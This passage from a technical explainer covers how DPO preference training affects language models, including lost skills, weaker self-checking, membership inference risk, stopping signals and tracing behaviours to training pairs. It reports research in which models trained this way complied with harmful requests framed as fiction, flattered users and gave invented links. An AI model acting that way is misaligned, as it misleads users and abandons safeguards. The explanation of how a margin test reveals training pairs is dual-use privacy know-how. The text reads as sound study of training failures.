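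But some of the lost variety may have been among bad answers. The same review cites evidence that preference-tuned models are more diverse when researchers count only high-quality outputs. It also lists chat templates, the fixed formatting around each message, as a cause of lost diversity, so researchers who compare a chat model with its base model can't attribute the whole drop to preference training.

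Chat benchmarks usually collect one answer per question, so they don't penalise a model that would repeat the same answer every time. The repetition matters when developers sample many solutions to a hard problem and keep the best, because near-identical attempts add little. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a modified objective that makes such samples more varied.

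### Skills outside the preference data

The DPO loss covers only the responses in the pairs, so nothing in it directly protects skills that those responses don't use. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei tested what happens to such skills. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, and on a collection of maths problems. They then ran one epoch of DPO on HH, which has little to do with either, using Zephyr's learning rate and batch size:

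| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 16.0% |

The model's score on MATH fell by about a quarter, while its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. An average over the tests would have hidden the damage. With TruthfulQA included, the average rose from 51.9% to 55.1% in the HellaSwag experiment and fell only from 39.6% to 39.0% in the maths experiment.

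Jiang, Huang and Wei call this overfitting, but it is better described as forgetting. When they instead ran SFT on HH's chosen responses, DPO on HH raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3% to 82.0%, so the HH pairs don't damage this skill in general. DPO brought the score to 80–82% from both starting points, which suggests that the model lost what it had recently gained from training for the test.

The proposed method, MPO, keeps training on the SFT examples alongside the preference pairs. It preserved most of the skills that were otherwise lost, as one would expect if the cause was forgetting. But it also gave the model more practice at the tests and used a different preference loss. Adding the same examples to ordinary DPO would have been a cleaner comparison. Another would have been to continue SFT on HH after the maths training, since any further training on unrelated text might have done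 the same damage. Models lose skills in RLHF too, and InstructGPT's developers countered this by mixing some of the original pre-training text into the reinforcement-learning stage.

Zephyr-7B and Tülu 2 appear to have lost some of their ability in languages other than English. In Interconnects, Lambert says that DPO "hammered" both models on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Their preference data, UltraFeedback, is mainly in English, so forgetting is a natural explanation. But if the test rewards short answers that match a reference, a model that has learned to write at length could also score lower even when its answers are correct. Reading the answers, or asking for short ones, would help separate these explanations.

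However, Zephyr-7B did well on academic tests for a model of its size. Its developers compared it with other models, which doesn't show whether DPO helped or harmed it, because a model with a strong base could score well even if DPO had lowered its scores.

The TruthfulQA result is also suspect because UltraFeedback's prompts include some of the test's questions. With this contamination, a model could score higher by memorising particular pairs. That may not explain the whole result, since Jiang, Huang and Wei saw TruthfulQA scores rise after training on HH instead. Scoring Zephyr only on the questions that aren't in UltraFeedback would show how much of its result remains.

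Some weaknesses in DPO models have causes other than DPO. Lambert notes that Zephyr was a clear outlier on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, and links this to the removal of refusals from Zephyr's SFT data.

### Failing to spot its own mistakes

A model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at detecting its own errors. *Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, then had the model solve new problems and check each of its answers.

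| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| Wrong answers that the model flagged as wrong | 67.8% | 44.7% |
| Right answers that the model flagged as wrong | 13.4% | 10.2% |

The test had 350 problems, so the percentages mean that the model got 59 wrong before training and caught 40 of those mistakes, then got 47 wrong afterwards and caught 21. Although the model made fewer mistakes after training, a user who relied on the check would have been worse off, because the number that slipped through rose from 19 to 26.

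These are small numbers. The accuracy gain of 12 problems could be chance. The fall in flagged mistakes is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is more likely to be real. Training may have fixed the obvious mistakes, which could explain part of the fall. But even if it had fixed 12 mistakes that the model used to catch and changed nothing else, the model would still have caught 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%.

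The training loss fell to near zero in one epoch of about 1,900 pairs from 2,000 problems. (Nikazad and Ramanujan say it started at about 7, ten times the usual 0.693, so their software must have scaled it differently.) Most of the pairs were new to the model when it computed its loss on them, so the low loss means it had learned a distinction that carried over from earlier pairs, rather than memorised the pairs. The distinction need not have been correctness, because wrong solutions may differ from right ones in some superficial way.

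The model may have forgotten how to check answers, since these pairs gave it no practice. But when Nikazad and Ramanujan trained another copy only on pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts, it still flagged just 46.3% of its mistakes, while rejecting only 4.3% of its right answers. Both copies had become more inclined to approve an answer.

If most of the answers in the verdict pairs were correct, the second copy may have learned that approving is usually right. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest more general causes, such as greater confidence in whatever resembles a preferred response, but tested none of them. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also describes RLHF and DPO models as tending to be confident whether or not they are right.

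### Revealing the training pairs

Overfitting in the strict sense can also do harm by making the training data easier to identify, which matters when preference pairs come from private conversations. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training data, often by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under a reference model. For a DPO model, that comparison is the log-ratio, which training changes directly.

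Zephyr-7B ranks every training pair correctly but misranks about a fifth of held-out pairs. Anyone with the released model and its SFT model could therefore compute a pair's margin to test whether the pair was in the training set. A negative margin is strong evidence that it wasn't, and a large positive margin is weaker evidence that it was.

In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO on two real datasets and found DPO models more vulnerable to membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether particular examples were in the training data. This is plausible because DPO trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, whereas in RLHF only the reward model trains on them.

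Their theoretical argument is weaker. They drop the KL penalty and derive upper limits on how far each method falls short of the best policy. DPO's limit is lower than PPO's on the training data and higher on new data, which they interpret as a tendency to overfit. But an upper limit doesn't determine the actual shortfall, so comparing two limits can't prove that one method overfits more.

Likelihood displacement can make a chosen response far less probable than it was before training. The model would then almost never write that response, but the large margin could still show that the pair was used in training. Researchers test separately for recitation, for example by planting made-up sequences, called canaries, in the training data and checking how probable the model makes them.

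*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that memorised text can persist through both RLHF and direct preference training. It also notes that models memorise more when a sequence appears more often. Three epochs of DPO show the model every pair three times, so the risk of memorisation could grow with each epoch even if the chat score doesn't change.

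## Deciding when to stop: which signals and settings help

Developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a DPO run. They have to decide when to end the run and which checkpoint to release. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of classifiers, treats these as related but distinct decisions. It found that even the measure a developer ultimately cares about may not reliably indicate when to stop.

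Noise may be one reason. Suppose a model's win rate has levelled off, and the developer ends the run at the first reading that is lower than the last. By luck alone, this has about a 50% chance of happening at the next reading, even if the win rate would have risen again later. It is safer to train for a fixed number of steps and compare the saved checkpoints afterwards. (A checkpoint from the middle of a run isn't quite the model that a shorter run would have produced, because its learning rate was still high.)

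### Training loss, held-out loss and accuracy

Training loss and training accuracy require no extra computation and are useful for detecting faults. The DPO loss should start at 0.693. If it starts at another value, the software may be scaling it differently, or the model may not be an exact copy of the reference model. If it stays at 0.693, the learning rate is probably too low.

During the first epoch, when every pair is new to the model, training loss is almost as informative as held-out loss. From the second epoch onwards, training loss mostly reflects how well the model has memorised the pairs.

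Early stopping is usually based on held-out loss, but when Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, choosing by held-out loss gave a worse checkpoint than choosing by win rate. This is a good reason to distrust the usual method. However, they show the gap only as curves for three runs, so the result doesn't establish how many points a developer would typically lose by relying on held-out loss.

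A developer can remove the effect of overconfidence by recomputing the held-out loss with a smaller β, which shrinks every margin without retraining the model or changing any ranking. Suppose a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly and every margin has a size of 5. Its loss is 1.257. With β at 22% of its training value, the margins shrink to 1.1 and the loss falls to 0.562, the lowest for this model at any β. If this adjusted loss keeps falling from one checkpoint to the next, the model is still getting better at ranking, even if the ordinary loss is rising.

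Held-out accuracy is unaffected by the model's confidence, but a precise estimate requires many preference pairs. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points with 64 pairs and about 1 point with 2,000.

### Ranking responses and writing them

Preference accuracy can be high even when the model is still more likely to generate the rejected response in most pairs. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −140. Training moves them to −149 and −144. The log-ratios are +1 and −4, so the margin is positive and the pair counts as correctly ranked. But the rejected response is still $e^5$, or about 150, times as probable as the chosen one.

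The order reverses only when the gap between the log-ratios exceeds the rejected response's initial lead, which is 10 here. With β = 0.1, that means a margin above 1. If the initial lead were 50, the margin would have to exceed 5, where the loss is only 0.007 and the pair has almost no further influence on training. A run can therefore finish with near-perfect preference accuracy while the model still gives the rejected response a higher raw probability in many pairs.

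Even the right order within every pair would not determine what the model writes, because the DPO loss doesn't constrain responses outside the data.

Training a model to rank responses also affects what it writes because similar responses share the same weights. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair. The chosen response and one with a similar meaning became more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. With many pairs in the same step, these side effects interfered with one another, and many chosen responses became less probable. Whether better ranking leads to better writing depends on how closely the pairs resemble what the model would write.

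### The sign of the chosen reward

Training software usually reports the average implicit reward of the chosen responses. A negative value means those responses have become less probable than under the reference model. Some decline is normal in chat training and can accompany better answers, but in a 2026 study of tool use it coincided with failure.

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. The benchmark, tau2-bench, has 375 tasks with simulated customers of an airline, a shop, a telecoms company and a bank. Tang built 161 preference pairs from the model's own attempts. Each pair comes from the turn where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged, and the successful attempt's action is the chosen response.

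Tang tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps. The table shows three of them, with the rejected reward calculated from the other two figures:

| β, learning rate, steps | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Preference accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, $5\times10^{-6}$, 100 | +0.03 | −2.80 | 2.83 | 93% | Better on airline, retail and banking |
| 0.20, $5\times10^{-6}$, 150 | −0.28 | −4.21 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
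| 0.15, $8\times10^{-6}$, 150 | −1.16 | −6.21 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe forgetting on airline and retail |

A developer who chose by margin or accuracy would have picked the last of these settings. Tang found that a positive chosen reward was the most useful guide across all 16 settings. Even in the best of the three settings, almost all of the margin came from making the rejected actions less probable.

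The banking collapse amounts to only about five of the 97 tasks, as the score fell from about 0.06 without DPO to 0.01. The overall gain from DPO was also small, from 0.338 to 0.355, or about six tasks in 375. Tang chose the winning setting by its score on the tasks that supplied the training pairs, which may have inflated the gain. The study covers one model and has no error bars.

Still, the sign of the chosen reward could plausibly matter more for tools than for chat. A chat answer has many equally good rewordings, so the chosen one can lose probability harmlessly. When an agent has to look up a particular booking, few other actions will work, so most of the probability lost by the correct call may go to mistakes.

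DPO lowered the score of an earlier version of Tang's model from 0.349 to 0.296 because the training pairs left out the planning instructions that the agent would receive in use. Neither the sign of the chosen reward nor any other measure on the pairs could reveal this omission, and held-out pairs built the same way would have had it too. The developer had to run the agent to discover the problem.

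### KL divergence, response length and win rate

These three measures all need new responses from the model, so a developer can compute them from the same batch.

KL divergence is most useful for comparing runs that use the same model and data. If earlier runs got worse beyond a certain KL, a later run that reaches that value should be checked more closely. If KL keeps rising while the win rate stays flat, the model is still changing without visible benefit.

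Response length is the easiest of the three to measure. A sudden increase is an early sign that the model is exaggerating a preference for longer answers, which happened within the first tenth of an epoch on Anthropic's HH dataset. Developers can also reduce this bias before training. Ettinger and colleagues observed that methods for building preference data often reward wordy answers, so they adjusted the Olmo 3 preference pairs to favour brevity.

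The win rate comes closest to measuring what the developer wants. It is most informative when the judge is not the model that labelled the pairs and the developer also checks the length-controlled win rate.

Developers could probably monitor the win rate during training, although Barla and colleagues argue that they can't and so can't rely on early stopping. By the paper's own figures, an epoch of training took 3.6 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, while generating and judging answers to AlpacaEval's instructions took about half an hour. Scoring the model after every epoch would therefore make a run about 14% longer.

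It also helps to compare checkpoints directly with each other. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If a developer scores two checkpoints separately against the SFT model, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Judging the two checkpoints' answers against each other reduces this to about 1.8, roughly the same effect as doubling the number of prompts. The developer should then report the final score on a different set of prompts, because chance has probably raised the selected checkpoint's score a little.

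### Learning rate, epochs and β

The number of epochs is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset, so a recommendation such as "three epochs" can't transfer between datasets of very different sizes. If Tang used a single GPU, 100 steps of eight pairs each made about five passes through the 161 pairs. Five passes through Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs would involve 1.3 million comparisons.

The learning rate, the number of updates and β can also partly substitute for one another. With an optimiser such as Adam, doubling the learning rate moves the model roughly as far in half as many updates. A lower β may substitute for extra epochs, as it seems to have done in Hugging Face's replication of Zephyr. Tang's worst setting in the table had a lower β, a higher learning rate and more steps than the best one, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the result worse.

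Developers tuning these settings should compare win rates at similar KL divergences, because runs with similar loss curves can differ greatly in how far the model has moved from the reference model. If two settings give the same win rate, the one with the smaller KL divergence is usually safer, because the model is less likely to have lost skills that the benchmark doesn't test.

More data also means more training. Olmo 3's developers tuned the number of preference pairs and used about 30% fewer than the 378,341 that *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports for the earlier OLMo 2.

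Losses such as IPO, or label smoothing, limit how large the margins grow. They don't remove the need to check what the model writes.

### Fresh pairs from the current model

In online or iterative DPO, the model generates new responses during training, and a judge or reward model labels them. In the version Kim and colleagues describe, the current model also becomes the reference model after each round.

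Their analysis suggests why fresh responses might help. In a simplified setting where training can adjust each response separately, a DPO step makes a response more probable if it beats its opponents more often than the model currently predicts. At the start, the model predicts a 50% win rate for every response. Suppose a mediocre answer beats a weak model's answers 90% of the time and a strong model's 30% of the time. DPO then makes it more probable if the dataset pairs it with the weak model's answers and less probable if the dataset pairs it with the strong model's.

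When training uses fresh pairs instead of a fixed dataset, a mediocre answer is compared with better ones as the model improves. Training can therefore make an answer less likely after first making it more likely.

Updating the reference model has a cost that is easy to overlook. If each round reached the best policy for the same reward $r$, then after $T$ rounds the result would be

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

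where $\pi_0$ is the original SFT model. Three rounds with β = 0.3 would therefore move the model as far as one round with β = 0.1. The KL divergence within each round could look modest while the total kept growing, so developers should also measure it from the original model.

Fresh pairs take a lot of computation, because the model has to generate several responses to every prompt before a reward model can pick the best and worst. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reduce this computation by choosing prompts before generating the responses. They favour prompts whose pairs should produce a large gradient, meaning that the model has not yet learned the preference. They report a threefold reduction in computation on three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with no loss of quality across 13 tasks.

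Selecting pairs with large gradients could also favour mislabelled ones. Fresh responses don't protect against a biased judge in either DPO or RLHF.

### Pessimistic ensembles

Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), a method from Barla and colleagues, is meant to make the stopping point less important. It splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a LoRA adapter on each. At each step of generation, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives each candidate token, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

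Here is an invented example with two adapters:

| Token | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Lowest | After rescaling | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 50% | 71% | 55% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 25% |

Adapter 1 strongly favours token C, perhaps because of a quirk in its part of the data. Averaging would give C a probability of 25%, but PEPO gives it only 14%. But if every part of the data rewards padded answers, all the adapters will learn to pad, and taking the lowest probability won't prevent it.

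PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, without the later fall seen with DPO. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with two other methods for preventing over-optimisation, χ²PO, which penalises movement away from the reference model more heavily, and DPO with an added SFT term. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, with each method at its best epoch:

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with SFT term |
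|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be evaluation noise, though each run used only one random seed. PEPO may be stable partly because each of its three adapters trains on a third of the pairs, and so makes a third as many updates per epoch as a DPO model would. Plotting the win rates against updates instead of epochs would show how much this matters.

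More adapters aren't always better, because each has less data to learn from. Two worked best for the 7-billion-parameter models, and adding more lowered the win rate. The token-by-token version also lacks the theoretical guarantee that Barla and colleagues prove for choosing between whole responses. They tried an exact version that samples whole responses, but it rejected nearly all of them as training continued, and one evaluation took about 80 hours.

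PEPO also produces a set of adapters rather than a single model. The adapters add little memory, but all of them have to run for every token. A developer who wants to continue with reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3's developers did, would have no ordinary checkpoint to start from.

### How recent open models choose their pairs

Since Zephyr, developers of open models have changed how they select the rejected response:

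| | Zephyr-7B | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | About 60,000 | 378,341 | 260,000 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 for about half the pairs, none for most of the others |
| Chosen response | Highest-rated | Highest-rated | Highest-rated, or from Qwen3 32B |
| Rejected response | Random choice from the rest | Random choice from the rest | Worst-rated, or from Qwen3 0.6B |

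According to slides from the RLHF Book, Olmo 3's developers included weak models in the pool that GPT-4.1 judged so that the rejected responses would be clearly worse. The slides describe a similar approach by the developers of SmolLM3, another open model from 2025.

A clearer contrast between chosen and rejected responses should reduce the number of pairs with nearly random labels, but it probably makes preference accuracy less useful for choosing a checkpoint. If most rejected responses come from a very weak model, the trained model can rank held-out pairs correctly just by recognising poor writing, and accuracy may approach its maximum long before the model's answers stop improving.

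Olmo 3's preference data also covers more than general chat. Ettinger and colleagues used about 24,000 prompts on Python programming, 26,000 on science and 35,000 on following precise instructions. The DPO loss therefore covers some of the skills that a model trained only on chat might forget.

The slides also list problems that a win rate might not reveal, including models that give their name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. This error could come from a few pairs, and a shorter run would reduce it only by also weakening everything else the model learns.

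### Tracing unwanted behaviour to its pairs

Developers can instead look for the pairs responsible. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this before training, developed by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The researchers run the preference pairs through a model and break its internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If a feature is consistently more active on the chosen responses than on the rejected ones, DPO will probably strengthen the associated behaviour.

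Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that these predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9). Most of the tests used Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset. DPO on Dolci improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Some of the pairs that contributed to this presented a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused.

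The labels here favoured compliant responses, so the model learned the preference in its training pairs, unlike in the case where training on pairs of refusals accidentally made a model more compliant.

Some of the changes were too specific for an ordinary benchmark to detect. A general test found little change in sycophancy, but the trained model had started to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. It also gave more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. One group of preference pairs taught it to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

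Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to prevent a model from learning an unwanted behaviour:

- remove the pairs or tokens that teach it;
- add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model;
- push the model's internal activity towards the behaviour during training, so that it has no need to learn it;
- subtract a score for the behaviour from the reward, much as Park and colleagues' length term corrects for long answers.

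To test these methods, the researchers planted unwanted traits in 5% of the SFT examples and 5% of the preference pairs. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the trained model did in about half its answers, including in unrelated contexts. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, although removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits.

Goodfire reports that its corrections prevented the loss of safety while keeping a similar gain in performance. They worked less well on some problems already in Dolci, only partly reducing the invented links and not fully removing the flattery about physics. The company is building the method into a commercial product, so independent replication would be valuable.

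During DPO, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. In a related study, Goodfire used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the preference pairs responsible. Removing those pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63% without harming general performance. Keeping the pairs but swapping their labels reduced it by 78%.

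Goodfire suggests that the larger reduction from swapping pairs, compared with removing them, is a sign of systematic mislabelling. But swapping could work better even if the original labels had followed the judge's instructions, because a swapped pair trains the model in the opposite direction, while a removed pair has no effect.

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the individual preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for its Olmo models, so Goodfire could change one part of the training process and compare the result with an official checkpoint. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose developer releases only the final weights.

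### A worked choice between three checkpoints

Here are some invented results from a two-epoch DPO run with β = 0.1. The developer wants a general chat model that also refuses unsafe requests. The win rates come from 805 prompts, scored by a judge that did not label the training pairs, and the refusal rates come from 400 unsafe requests.

| | Half an epoch | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
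| Training loss | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Held-out loss | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Held-out accuracy (2,000 pairs) | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| Chosen reward | +0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| KL divergence | 6 | 14 | 41 |
| Mean response length, in tokens | 260 | 290 | 410 |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 57% | 63% | 66% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 56% | 62% | 60% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 91% | 90% | 78% |

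The half-epoch checkpoint is better on held-out loss and the sign of the chosen reward, but the one-epoch checkpoint's win rate is 6 percentage points higher, about 2.5 standard errors, and most of that gain remains after correcting for length. Its held-out loss is only slightly higher, and its accuracy has not fallen. For a chat model, a small drop in the probability of the chosen responses isn't a good enough reason to reject the checkpoint with better answers.

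The two-epoch checkpoint has the highest raw win rate, but its 3-point lead over the one-epoch checkpoint is only about 1.3 standard errors. Its answers are 41% longer, and the lead disappears with length control. Its KL divergence has nearly tripled. The most serious problem is the refusal rate, which has fallen by 12 points, or almost five standard errors.

The developer should keep the one-epoch checkpoint. Before trying a longer run again, it would be worth looking for pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request. If removing them keeps the refusal rate near 90% in the second epoch, the developer can compare the new two-epoch model directly with the one-epoch checkpoint, preferably with human judges.
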